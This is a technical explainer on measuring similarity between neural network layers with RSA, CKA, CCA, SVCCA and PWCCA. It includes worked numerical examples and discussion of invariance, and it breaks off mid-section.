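# Comparing the layers of one neural network with representational similarity analysis and canonical correlation analysis

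## Layers, activations and the question of similarity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and canonical correlation analysis (CCA) are statistical methods for measuring how similar two sets of recorded responses to the same stimuli are. RSA comes from neuroscience. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes its use there to compare brain areas, individuals and species. Machine learning researchers apply both methods to recordings from the layers of artificial neural networks. They compute a score for every pair of layers in a network and display the scores as a heatmap. Two models can produce similar heatmaps without representing their inputs alike, because each score compares two layers within the same model.

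### From inputs to activation matrices

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and computes a new list for the layer after. The numbers in the new list are the activations of the layer's units, or neurons. Layers of one network can differ a lot in width, or number of units. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained image classifiers with 96 channels in the first layer (a channel is a unit that repeats across positions in the image) and 4,096 units in each of two later layers.

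A researcher records a layer by running the network on a fixed list of n inputs, the probe set, and saving every unit's output. These outputs form the layer's activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit. Each row is the layer's representation of one input, and each column contains one unit's responses to the whole probe set. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) treats that column as the unit's representation. A complete description of a unit would list its output for every possible input, which is impossible in practice, so researchers use a finite dataset instead. Every later similarity score therefore applies to that probe set, and two layers that are similar on photographs of animals could still differ on X-rays.

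One probe set gives as many activation matrices as the network has layers, all with the same n rows in the same order.

### Residual connections

In a plain network each layer passes on only what it has computed. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that such networks got worse when they grew deeper: on a standard image benchmark a plain network of 34 layers made 28.54% errors and one of 18 layers 27.94%. The deeper network did worse on its own training data too, which rules out overfitting. Their remedy was the residual connection. A layer, or a short run of layers, computes an update F(x) from its input x, and the network adds the input back in:

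y = F(x) + x

The addition is element by element, so unit 1 is added to unit 1, and so on. If a layer is not useful, training can push F towards zero so that the input passes through unchanged. With residual connections, the 34-layer network had an error rate of 25.03%, lower than that of its 18-layer counterpart.

In a transformer, the design behind modern language models, each layer updates the representation it receives by adding first the output of its attention step, which moves information between words, and then the output of its MLP, which works on each word separately (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024, *Tending Towards Stability*). The representation at any depth is therefore the starting representation plus every update so far, a running sum called the residual stream. Two consecutive representations share every term of this sum except the latest updates, so a high similarity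 between them is partly due to the shared terms.

The activation matrix also depends on which of the two quantities a researcher records. Diehl Martinez and colleagues record the updates, while *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) uses the running sum. In ordinary speech, both are called "the activations of layer 5".

Some recent models add another choice about which activations to record. DeepSeek (2026) built its V4 models with hyper-connections, which widen the residual stream into several parallel streams. Each layer reads a weighted mix of the streams and writes its output back to all of them. The streams also mix with one another between layers. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, report growing adoption of such designs in frontier language models and use four streams in their experiments. With four streams, one could record the full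 state, which is four times as wide as a layer's input, or only the mix that the layer reads. Older heatmaps of transformers come from the single-stream design.

### Why units cannot be matched one to one

The numbering of units in a layer is arbitrary, so two layers cannot be compared by correlating unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and averaging the results, even if the layers have equal width. If one layer has 96 units and the other 4,096, most units in the wider layer also have no counterpart.

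The reason takes one line. In a simple network with one hidden layer, the output is a sum over the hidden units,

a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + …

where w and b are a unit's incoming weights and offset, σ is a fixed nonlinear function and a holds the unit's outgoing weights. Swapping two units together with their weights swaps two terms of a sum, and the sum stays the same. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey this permutation symmetry along with others that depend on the architecture. Training has no reason to prefer one order over another.

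Li and colleagues tried to get around the problem by searching for the best order of the units. They trained four networks of the same design, each from a different random starting point, or seed. The networks' accuracies were almost identical, between 58.65% and 58.84%. They then paired each first-layer unit in one network with the unit in another that correlated with it most. The best pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3. Much of the mismatch therefore came from the order of the units, but some units had no single counterpart in the other network.

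Residual connections are a partial exception. They add states unit by unit, so the states along one network's residual path share an order, and reordering one of them alone would add the wrong units together. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) accordingly counts linear residual connections among the design features that break the symmetry. This helps only within one network, because a second network trained from another seed has its own order. Even the shared order is one choice among many. In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) rotates the hidden coordinates of language models and adjusts the neighbouring weights to compensate, without changing the models' outputs.

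### The similarity index and its two kinds of matrix

Researchers compare layers using a similarity index, a function s(X, Y) that takes two activation matrices and returns one number. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) gives the general definition. The two matrices must have the same probe inputs as rows, but their columns may differ in number and meaning. RSA and the closely related centered kernel alignment (CKA) compare how the two layers arrange the inputs relative to one another, while CCA finds combinations of units in each layer that correlate across inputs.

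The definition does not require that X and Y come from the same network, and this is where two quite different tables arise. Take two networks of three layers each, A and B, run both on the same probe set, and compute s for every pair among the six layers:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | a₁₂ | a₁₃ | c₁₁ | c₁₂ | c₁₃ |
| A2 | a₁₂ | 1 | a₂₃ | c₂₁ | c₂₂ | c₂₃ |
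| A3 | a₁₃ | a₂₃ | 1 | c₃₁ | c₃₂ | c₃₃ |
| B1 | c₁₁ | c₂₁ | c₃₁ | 1 | b₁₂ | b₁₃ |
| B2 | c₁₂ | c₂₂ | c₃₂ | b₁₂ | 1 | b₂₃ |
| B3 | c₁₃ | c₂₃ | c₃₃ | b₁₃ | b₂₃ | 1 |

The top left block (the a's) is the within-model matrix of A, and the bottom right block (the b's) is the within-model matrix of B. The top right block (the c's) is the cross-model matrix, and the bottom left block is its transpose if the index is symmetric. A within-model matrix has 1s on its diagonal because each of those entries compares a layer with itself. In the cross-model matrix, c₁₁ is the similarity between two different layers, so it can take any value the index allows. The cross-model matrix may not be square, since A and B can differ in depth.

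If networks A and B have three layers each, their six layers form fifteen pairs, of which three are within A, three are within B, and nine combine a layer from each. Separate heatmaps of A and B show only the similarities within each network. A claim that A and B represent inputs alike is about the nine similarities between the networks, which the similarities within each network don't determine.

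Some studies compute both within-model and cross-model similarity matrices. *Logic Before Language* (2026) examines language models trained on formal material before text. Its within-model matrices, computed at successive checkpoints, show how each model's layers become less similar to one another. Its cross-model matrices compare each of these models with one trained only on text. The model that began with logical derivations differs most from the text-only model in its middle layers, 4 to 9.

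### Invariance

The order of units is arbitrary, so a usable index has to give the same score when the columns are reordered. An index is invariant to a kind of change if applying that change to either layer never alters the score. Four kinds of change matter most, and a toy layer whose two units represent three inputs as the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) shows how they differ.

| Change to the activation matrix X | Formula | Distances between the three inputs |
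|---|---|---|
| None | X | 1, 1, 1.41 |
| Reordering the units | XP, with P a permutation matrix | 1, 1, 1.41 |
| Rotation (reflections included) | XQ, with QᵀQ = I | 1, 1, 1.41 |
| Uniform scaling, here by 2 | 2X | 2, 2, 2.83 |
| An invertible linear map, here stretching unit 1 tenfold | XA, with A invertible | 10, 1, 10.05 |

Every reordering is a rotation in this broad sense, and the first three kinds of change are all invertible linear maps. An index invariant to every invertible linear map is therefore invariant to every change in the table. Adding a constant to a unit's activations is a separate change, and researchers usually remove its effect beforehand by subtracting each column's mean.

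Researchers disagree about how much invariance a similarity index should have. Raghu and colleagues wanted invariance to all invertible linear maps. The argument for this is that the next layer begins by multiplying X by its weights W. Replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix A, leaves the product XW unchanged, so the network's output stays the same. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes such a replacement at the last layer of a classifier. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarities between hidden states changed.

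Kornblith and colleagues accept the algebra but reject the conclusion. They prove that if a layer has at least as many units as there are probe inputs, an index that is invariant to invertible linear maps gives the same score for any representation of full rank, because such a map can turn any one of these representations into any other. They also argue that the stretching matters, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Networks trained from different seeds develop similar large directions of variation, so an index that discards scale discards something the networks have in common. They settle on invariance to rotation and uniform scaling only.

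The two positions address different questions, one about what a following layer could read out of a representation and the other about the geometry that training produces. The choice of invariance seems to largely determine what "alike" means in a given heatmap. Too little invariance also causes problems. Karasan applied a standard, coordinate-dependent procedure for counting the important components of a representation. In one test, a change of coordinates altered the count for 1,141 of 1,200 texts while the model's function stayed the same.

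### Three senses of "convergence"

The word "convergence" turns up constantly beside these matrices, with three meanings.

To see when a layer settles during training, researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, and compare the layer at each checkpoint with the same layer at the end. In 2017 Raghu and colleagues found that the layers of image networks settle in order, starting with those nearest the input. Diehl Martinez and colleagues saw the same order in 2024 in Pythia, a family of language models, and found that larger models settle sooner. A fifth of the way through training, the MLP updates of the model with 2.8 billion parameters had a similarity score of 0.8 with their final state, while those of the two smallest models scored about 0.5. Later studies agree about the early layers but agree less about the rest. *Layer by Layer* (2025) also reports that Pythia's first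 layers change little after the initial phase of training. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025), which used a different similarity index and three of the smaller models, found that only the first two layers reached their final state before training ended. In all such comparisons, the score is perfect at the end of training because the last checkpoint is compared with itself.

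The word can also mean that neighbouring layers of one trained network are alike. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* gives an extreme case, a 12-layer language model in which layers 6 to 12 have an average CKA of 0.998 with one another and 0.060 with the first five. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) shows a more gradual pattern in mBERT, a multilingual model, where similarity declines as layers get further apart.

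Representational convergence is the claim that different models come to represent the same inputs in similar ways. Li and colleagues called it "convergent learning" when they compared networks trained from four different seeds. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measures it across 14 language models and finds an average CKA of 0.612, lower than the 0.864 for untrained versions of the models.

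Models do not necessarily become more alike as they train. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) tracked Pythia models of several sizes, with five random seeds per size, and compared their output predictions rather than their layers. Between training steps 256 and 2,000, the models got better at predicting text while their predictions grew less alike. The smallest models' predictions differed about as much at the end of training as at the start.

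Representational convergence is the kind that matters to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. If different models represent inputs alike, findings about one might apply to another, and researchers would not have to start over with each new model.

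## Comparing layers by the distances between inputs: RSA and CKA

The same row in two layers' activation matrices represents the same input, such as a photograph or sentence, but the layers' units have no natural one-to-one match. RSA and CKA therefore first measure how the inputs are positioned relative to one another within each layer, then compare these arrangements between layers.

### The RSA procedure

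*Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed the method as a way to test computational models of the brain against recordings of brain activity. The matching problem is worse there, because nobody can say in advance which unit of a model corresponds to which neuron, or to which voxel (a small block of tissue) in a brain scan. For two layers of one network, the procedure is as follows.

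1. Run the probe set through the network and save the activation matrices X and Y of the two layers.
2. Compute the distance between every pair of rows of X. These distances form an n by n table, the layer's representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). Do the same for Y.
3. Write the entries above the diagonal of each RDM as a list, in the same order for both layers. The diagonal holds only zeros and the lower half repeats the upper, so each list has n(n − 1)/2 entries.
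4. Correlate the two lists. The correlation is the RSA score.

A first-order comparison compares the activations themselves, which requires knowing which unit in one layer corresponds to which unit in the other. RSA is a second-order comparison, because it compares the relations among inputs in one layer with the relations among the same inputs in the other. For n inputs, a layer of 96 units and a layer of 4,096 both give an n by n RDM, and reordering a layer's units doesn't change its RDM. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about brains, that the distance matrix leaves out the roles of individual neurons, so animals and models can be compared directly.

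Researchers soon applied RSA within single systems too. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists comparing processing stages inside one brain or model among its uses. Each layer needs only one RDM, however many other layers it is compared with, so comparing every pair of layers in a 24-layer network takes 24 RDMs and 276 correlations. Each RDM grows quickly with the size of the probe set, and 1,000 inputs give 499,500 distances per layer.

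### Four inputs in two layers

In a small example, two consecutive layers of one network have a single unit each, and the probe set has four inputs, A to D. Their activations are 0, 1, 3 and 7 in the first layer and 0, 2, 3 and 9 in the next. With one unit per layer, the distance between two inputs is the absolute difference between their activations.

| Pair | Distance, first layer | Rank | Distance, next layer | Rank | Difference in rank |
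|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| A–C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A–D | 7 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| B–C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B–D | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| C–D | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Spearman's correlation compares the ranks. For m pairs without ties it is 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), where d is the difference in rank. Here m is 6 and the squared differences add up to 2, so the score is 1 − 12/210 = 0.943.

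The two layers' rankings differ only in which pair is closest, A and B in the first layer and B and C in the next. Much of the agreement comes from input D, which is far from the others in both layers and so accounts for the three largest distances in each list. Without D, the ranks are 1, 3, 2 in the first layer and 2, 3, 1 in the next, and the score drops to 0.5. Three distances are too few for a serious estimate, but a small group of unusual inputs can raise the score in the same way in a larger probe set.

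### What the choice of distance and correlation changes

RSA is a family of indexes. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, defines it with two functions that researchers can choose. The inner function compares two inputs within a layer, and the outer function compares the resulting lists, one from each layer.

The inner function is usually Euclidean distance or correlation distance. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two rows of the activation matrix, so it depends on both the strength and the pattern of the units' responses. Correlation distance is 1 − r, where r is the Pearson correlation between the two rows across units, so it depends only on the pattern. Two inputs with activations (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) have a correlation distance of 0 but a Euclidean distance of 33.7. Two inputs with weak responses, (0.01, 0.02, 0.03) and (0.03, 0.02, 0.01), have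 a Euclidean distance of only about 0.03 but a correlation distance of 2, the maximum. Correlation distance is undefined for a layer with one unit, because a single activation has no pattern across units.

The outer function is usually a Pearson correlation, which depends on the sizes of the distances, or a Spearman correlation, which depends only on their order. If D's activation in the next layer were 90 instead of 9, every rank in the table would stay the same, so the Spearman score would still be 0.943. The Pearson correlation between the two lists of distances would fall from 0.953 to 0.876.

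Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, recommend a rank correlation when a theory predicts only the order of the distances, and Pearson's correlation when it also predicts their spacing. When a distance of zero is meaningful, they recommend the cosine between the lists of distances, which, unlike Pearson's correlation, doesn't subtract the mean distance first. Their main concern is measurement noise, which makes estimated distances too large on average. Such noise matters much less in an artificial network, which normally gives the same activations each time it processes the same input.

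Correlation distance is often combined with Spearman's correlation. *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment* uses this combination to compare each layer of a vision model with brain scans, on sets of 10 to 50 images. Choosing Spearman's or Pearson's correlation may make little difference. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) repeated its analysis of brain scans with Spearman's in place of Pearson's, and the two sets of scores across brain regions correlated at 0.99. I expect less agreement when a few inputs lie very far from the others, as in the example with 90.

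### From Gram matrices to CKA

CKA starts from inner products instead of distances. The inner product of two rows multiplies their activations unit by unit and adds up the results, so it is large when the same units respond strongly to both inputs. All the inner products of a layer together form its Gram matrix, K = XXᵀ, which is again n by n. The distances follow from it:

d²ᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

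*The Geometry of Updates* (2026) uses this identity to prove that RSA with Euclidean distances depends on nothing but the two layers' Gram matrices.

Unlike distances, inner products depend on where zero lies. Adding 100 to every activation in the four-input example leaves all the distances unchanged, but it makes all the inner products huge and nearly equal, and the cosine between the two Gram matrices rises to 0.9999. Centering X, which means subtracting each column's mean before computing the inner products, removes this dependence. Computing HKH, where H = I − 11ᵀ/n is the centering matrix, gives the same result. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) added this step to an older, uncentered definition of alignment between kernels, which are functions that score how similar two inputs are. Kornblith and colleagues applied the centered version to neural network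 layers in 2019.

With K and L as the centered Gram matrices of the two layers, linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · √Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

If we treat each matrix as a vector of n² numbers, the numerator is the inner product of the two vectors and the denominator is the product of their lengths, so CKA is the cosine of the angle between them.

For the four inputs, the mean activation is 2.75 in the first layer and 3.5 in the next, which gives these centered values:

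| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, x | −2.75 | −1.75 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| Next layer, y | −3.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 5.5 |

Each layer has one unit, so Kᵢⱼ is xᵢxⱼ and Lᵢⱼ is yᵢyⱼ. The numerator is therefore (Σxᵢyᵢ)² = 35.5² = 1260.25. The lengths of the two lists are Σxᵢ² = 28.75 and Σyᵢ² = 45. The score is 1260.25/(28.75 × 45) = 0.974, which for one-unit layers is also the squared correlation between the two units.

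Kornblith and colleagues point out that the numerator of linear CKA equals ‖YᵀX‖²_F, the sum of the squared inner products between every column of X and every column of Y. CKA can therefore be read as comparing every unit in one layer with every unit in the other, which also explains why it doesn't need units to be paired. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so linear CKA ranges from 0 to 1, whereas an RSA score can go down to −1.

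Other kernels can replace the inner product. The most common is the RBF kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), which falls towards zero as the distance d grows. A small σ gives more weight to close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance and found that the RBF and linear versions gave similar results in most of their experiments.

### Why one large component can decide the score

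Principal components are the directions along which a layer's activations vary, in order of how much variance each carries. Component i of layer X has a pattern over the inputs, the unit-length vector uᵢ, and an eigenvalue λᵢ, which is proportional to its variance. Layer Y has patterns vⱼ and eigenvalues μⱼ. In these terms, Kornblith and colleagues show that

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

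CKA measures how well the pattern of each component in one layer agrees with the pattern of each component in the other, and weights each pair's agreement by the product of the two components' variances. CCA weights all pairs equally.

Because CKA weights each pair of components by the product of their eigenvalues, large components influence it more than their share of the variance would suggest. Suppose two layers each have one component with an eigenvalue of 100 and 99 components with an eigenvalue of 1, and the probe set is large enough for the components they don't share to be uncorrelated. If the layers share only the large component, their CKA is 10,000/10,099, or 0.990, although about half the variance in each layer has no counterpart in the other. If they instead share only the 99 small components, their CKA is 0.010.

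Experiments support this. *Geometric Stability* (2026) removed the leading component from synthetic representations, and their CKA with the originals fell from 1.0 to 0.27. When it kept only the 300 largest components of real representations, their CKA with the full versions was still 0.972 for vision and 0.993 for language.

Small components can still carry useful information. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) deleted components from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with the smallest. The change in CKA became detectable only when 97% of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, on a task where guessing gives 50%. The change in orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one representation onto the other and measures the remaining mismatch, became detectable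 when about 85% were gone and accuracy was 70%.

*Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) ran a similar test on an 18-layer image network and counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two seeds. Averaged over the first and last layers, the detection threshold was 99% for CKA and 90.25% for the index the paper proposes.

Whether weighting by variance is a fault depends on the purpose of the comparison. Kornblith and colleagues do it deliberately, because networks trained from different seeds share the high-variance components. Near the output of their image networks, the shared part had about 10 dimensions, the number of classes in the task. A high CKA between two such layers is therefore good evidence that they separate the classes similarly, but only weak evidence about finer structure.

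### Which changes leave the scores alone

Klabunde and colleagues note that, for indexes of this kind, a change does not affect the score if it leaves the table of pairwise similarities the same. Whether other changes affect the score depends on the two choices above.

| Change to one layer | RSA, Euclidean distance, Spearman | RSA, correlation distance, Spearman | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | Same score | Same score | Same score |
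| Rotation (reflections included) | Same score | Can change | Same score |
| Uniform scaling | Same score | Same score | Same score |
| Adding a constant to one unit | Same score | Can change | Same score |
| Scaling each input's row by its own positive factor | Can change | Same score | Can change |
| Stretching one unit among several | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Distorting the distances but keeping their order | Same score | Same score | Can change |

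A rotation can change the correlation distance between inputs because this distance subtracts each row's mean across units, and a rotation can change that mean. For example, two inputs with activations (1, 0) and (1, 2) have a Euclidean distance of 2 and a correlation distance of 2. Flipping the sign of the second unit turns the rows into (1, 0) and (1, −2). The Euclidean distance is still 2, but the correlation distance is now 0.

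None of the three indexes is invariant to stretching a single unit, and duplicating a unit affects the distances in the same way. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) consider a network in which one unit has many identical copies that share its outgoing weight equally. The network computes the same function as before, yet its RSA score with the original can stay well below 1 however many copies there are. In the toy layer from the section on invariance, with inputs at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), a hundred copies of the first unit act on the distances like a tenfold stretch, giving a CKA of 0.796 and a Spearman RSA score of 0.866 with the original layer. Yamins and Nayebi propose counting once, at a standard size, each unit that the function needs, but finding those units in a large trained network is hard.

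### How RSA and CKA relate

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) treats RSA and CKA as closely related methods that both compare XXᵀ with YYᵀ. Diedrichsen and colleagues prove that one version of RSA is identical to linear CKA. This version whitens two lists of squared Euclidean distances and then takes the cosine between them. Whitening is a linear transformation that removes the correlations between entries of an RDM, which arise because an error in the activations for input A affects every distance that involves A. If all inputs have equal and independent noise and no true differences, the estimates of two distances that share an input correlate at 0.25. In the four-input example, whitening lowers the cosine between the squared distances from 0.988 to 0.974.

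Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, shows that RSA and CKA become largely equivalent, without whitening, once RSA includes a centering step. For squared Euclidean distances, subtracting the row mean and the column mean from each entry of the RDM, adding the overall mean, and multiplying by −½ gives the centered Gram matrix. For A and B in the first layer, the result is −½(1 − 14.75 − 10.25 + 14.375) = 4.8125, the same as −2.75 × −1.75.

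As researchers normally run them, though, the two methods give different scores, and CKA's tend to be higher. This is partly because CKA keeps the diagonal of the Gram matrix and the mean of the other entries, while RSA removes them. Yamins and Nayebi show that Pearson RSA on inner products is also a cosine, computed after setting the diagonal to zero and subtracting that mean. The diagonal holds each input's squared distance from the centre, and in the example D's diagonal entry alone supplies 43% of CKA's numerator. Removing the diagonal and the mean lowers the score from 0.974 to 0.946.

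RSA and CKA also have different zero points. A layer that places all four inputs at equal distances from one another holds no information about which inputs are alike. An RSA correlation with this layer is undefined because its distances do not vary, but the first layer of the example has a CKA of 0.577 with it. Diedrichsen and colleagues describe the same behaviour in their noise-corrected version of CKA, where most models score close to 1, and they advise comparing every score with that of an equal-distance model. CKA is also biased upward when the probe set is small. A CKA of 0.9 is therefore a weaker result than an RSA correlation of 0.9, and the colours of CKA and RSA heatmaps are not comparable.

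RSA and CKA scores are more similar in pattern than in level. In the brain-scan analysis that compared Pearson and Spearman RSA, CKA identified the same three main regions, and its scores correlated with those of Pearson RSA at 0.91. The remaining differences were systematic, with CKA scores relatively higher in a region that responds to objects and lower in early visual cortex. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* attributes this to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components.

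## Comparing layers by matched directions: CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling published in 1936, works on the columns of the activation matrices, not on distances or inner products between their rows. It finds a weighted sum of the units in each layer so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the probe set, then finds further pairs of sums one at a time. The variants SVCCA and PWCCA give less influence to directions that carry little of a layer's activity.

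### A layer as a subspace

Raghu and colleagues introduced CCA as a way to compare the layers of deep networks in 2017. They treat each unit's column as one vector, which has 50 coordinates in the 50-image example from Raghu's *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA* (2017). A layer is the subspace that its units' vectors span, which is the set of all weighted sums of those vectors. For example, the vectors of two units usually span a plane.

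The whole subspace matters because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums of the units, and every such sum lies in that subspace. The columns of X and XA span the same subspace for any invertible matrix A, so reordering, rotating or stretching the units doesn't change it. CCA measures the angles between the two layers' subspaces, which lie in the same n-dimensional space, and each canonical correlation is the cosine of one angle.

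### Canonical correlations step by step

*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) derives the correlations by whitening both layers. The steps below use activation matrices X and Y with p₁ and p₂ units, where p₁ ≤ p₂.

1. Center both matrices by subtracting each column's mean.
2. Whiten each layer: compute Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2), and Q_Y in the same way. The columns of Q_X span the same subspace as those of X, but they are uncorrelated and all have length 1.
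3. Multiply the whitened layers to get M = Q_XᵀQ_Y, a p₁ by p₂ table of the correlations between their columns.
4. Take the singular value decomposition M = URVᵀ. The singular values on the diagonal of R, from largest to smallest, are the canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, and so on.

The last step works because any weighted sum of X's units, scaled to length 1, equals Q_X u for some vector u of length 1. Its correlation with a sum Q_Y v from the other layer, where v also has length 1, is uᵀMv. The largest possible value of uᵀMv is, by definition, the first singular value of M. Each later singular value is the largest correlation between two sums that are uncorrelated with all the earlier pairs.

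A small example has four inputs and two layers of two units each, with columns that are already centered.

| Input | X, unit 1 | X, unit 2 | Y, unit 1 | Y, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| C | 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| D | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

No unit in X correlates with a unit in Y at more than 0.707. But adding the two units of X gives 2, 2, −2, −2, which is twice Y's first unit, so the first canonical correlation is 1. Subtracting them gives 2, −2, 2, −2, which correlates with Y's second unit at 0.707, the second canonical correlation.

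### From correlations to one score

CCA returns up to p₁ correlations, and a heatmap needs one number per pair of layers. Kornblith and colleagues use two summaries:

mean CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρ_p₁)/p₁

mean squared CCA = (ρ₁² + … + ρ_p₁²)/p₁

In the example, the mean correlation is 0.854 and the mean squared correlation is 0.75. Squaring shrinks weak correlations the most, so the mean square is never higher than the mean. The mean square is also the fraction of the variance of the whitened X that a linear regression on Y explains, here 75%.

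Both summaries count every direction equally and divide by the width of the narrower layer. Raghu and colleagues describe a case where this hides a difference between layers. Layer A has 50 dimensions. Layers B and C each have 200, of which 50 match A perfectly. The other 150 are noise in B and useful information in C. CCA gives a score of 1 for both A with B and A with C.

### SVCCA: dropping the small directions

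Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) adds one step before CCA. It computes the singular value decomposition of each centered layer and keeps only the largest directions needed to account for 99% of the variance. CCA then compares the two reduced layers, and the score is the mean correlation.

For A, B and C, this step would cut B to about 50 directions, if its noise is small, and leave C with 200. The mean correlation with A is still 1 for both, because the narrower layer still has 50 directions. The difference between B and C appears only in the number of directions kept, which a heatmap of SVCCA scores doesn't show.

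Raghu and colleagues argue that trained networks use only a small part of their layers' dimensions. When they restricted the output of a 512-unit layer in an image network to the 25 leading directions that SVCCA found, the network stayed nearly as accurate without retraining. There is also a numerical reason to discard very small directions, which is that whitening magnifies them to full size. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that tiny changes in the activations can then alter the correlations.

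SVCCA loses some of CCA's invariance because it discards directions. Batch normalization, for instance, shifts and rescales each unit, so plain CCA between a layer and its normalized version is exactly 1. Raghu and colleagues report SVCCA scores slightly below 1 for such pairs, because the rescaling changes which directions make up the 99% of variance that SVCCA keeps.

The 99% threshold is defined in two ways. Klabunde and colleagues define it by variance, which is proportional to the squares of the singular values. The appendix of the original SVCCA paper sums the singular values without squaring them, which keeps more directions.

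### PWCCA: weighting the correlations

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction but replaces the plain mean of the correlations with a weighted one. Morcos and colleagues proposed it after comparing layers during training with the same layers at the end and finding that many of the canonical correlations were still changing long after the networks' performance had settled. Directions that settled early stayed stable for the rest of training, while the others soon lost their correlation with the layer. Morcos and colleagues concluded that a layer consists of signal that the task needs and noise that it doesn't, and that the plain mean underestimates similarity because it counts both equally. However, late change is only indirect evidence that the task doesn't need a direction.

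PWCCA therefore weights each correlation by how much of the layer its direction accounts for. If hᵢ is the i-th matched direction in X, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the vector of unit j, then

αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ·xⱼ|

PWCCA(X, Y) = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ

In a synthetic test with 200 units and 2,000 inputs, Morcos and colleagues gave two layers some shared dimensions and filled the rest with independent noise. They made the noise weaker than the signal, as they expect it to be in real networks. As the proportion of shared dimensions fell, the unweighted mean of the CCA correlations fell sharply, PWCCA stayed largely the same, and SVCCA came in between. If the noise had been as strong as the signal, PWCCA's weights would have been nearly equal and PWCCA would have fallen too.

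Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the inner products and the correlations in the formula turns PWCCA into ordinary linear regression. Unlike regression, PWCCA is sensitive to rotations of X because its formula uses absolute values. Klabunde and colleagues also list PWCCA as sensitive to the order of the units, but this seems to be a mistake, since a sum over units does not depend on their order.

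### Reading an asymmetric matrix

PWCCA takes its weights from only one layer, so PWCCA(X, Y) and PWCCA(Y, X) can differ. Suppose X contains a feature f with variance 100 and a feature g with variance 1, while Y contains f with variance 1 and a feature h with variance 100, and all three features are uncorrelated. The canonical correlations are 1 for f and 0 for the rest. The score is 10/11, or 0.91, with X's weights, because f makes up most of X, and 1/11, or 0.09, with Y's weights.

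When the row layer supplies the weights, a PWCCA matrix should therefore be read along its rows. The entry in row X and column Y shows how well Y matches the parts that are large in X. Kornblith and colleagues instead make the matrix symmetric by adding it to its transpose. Halving the sum keeps the scores between 0 and 1 but loses the difference between the two scores for each pair of layers. In the example, the halved sum is 0.5, the same as the unweighted mean.

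*What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) uses PWCCA to compare the layers of speech models with external properties, and reports that the original PWCCA code takes the weights from the layer with fewer dimensions. Most transformers have the same width at every layer, so this rule can't determine which layer to use for them, and a paper that prints a PWCCA heatmap needs to state which layer the weights came from.

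### How far the summaries differ on real layers

notebook.community's *001 Introduction* is a copy of a tutorial from the code library for both methods, Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). It takes two networks of the same design, trained separately to recognize handwritten digits, and compares their second hidden layers, each with 500 units, on 10,000 images. It also computes every score on random numbers of the same dimensions.

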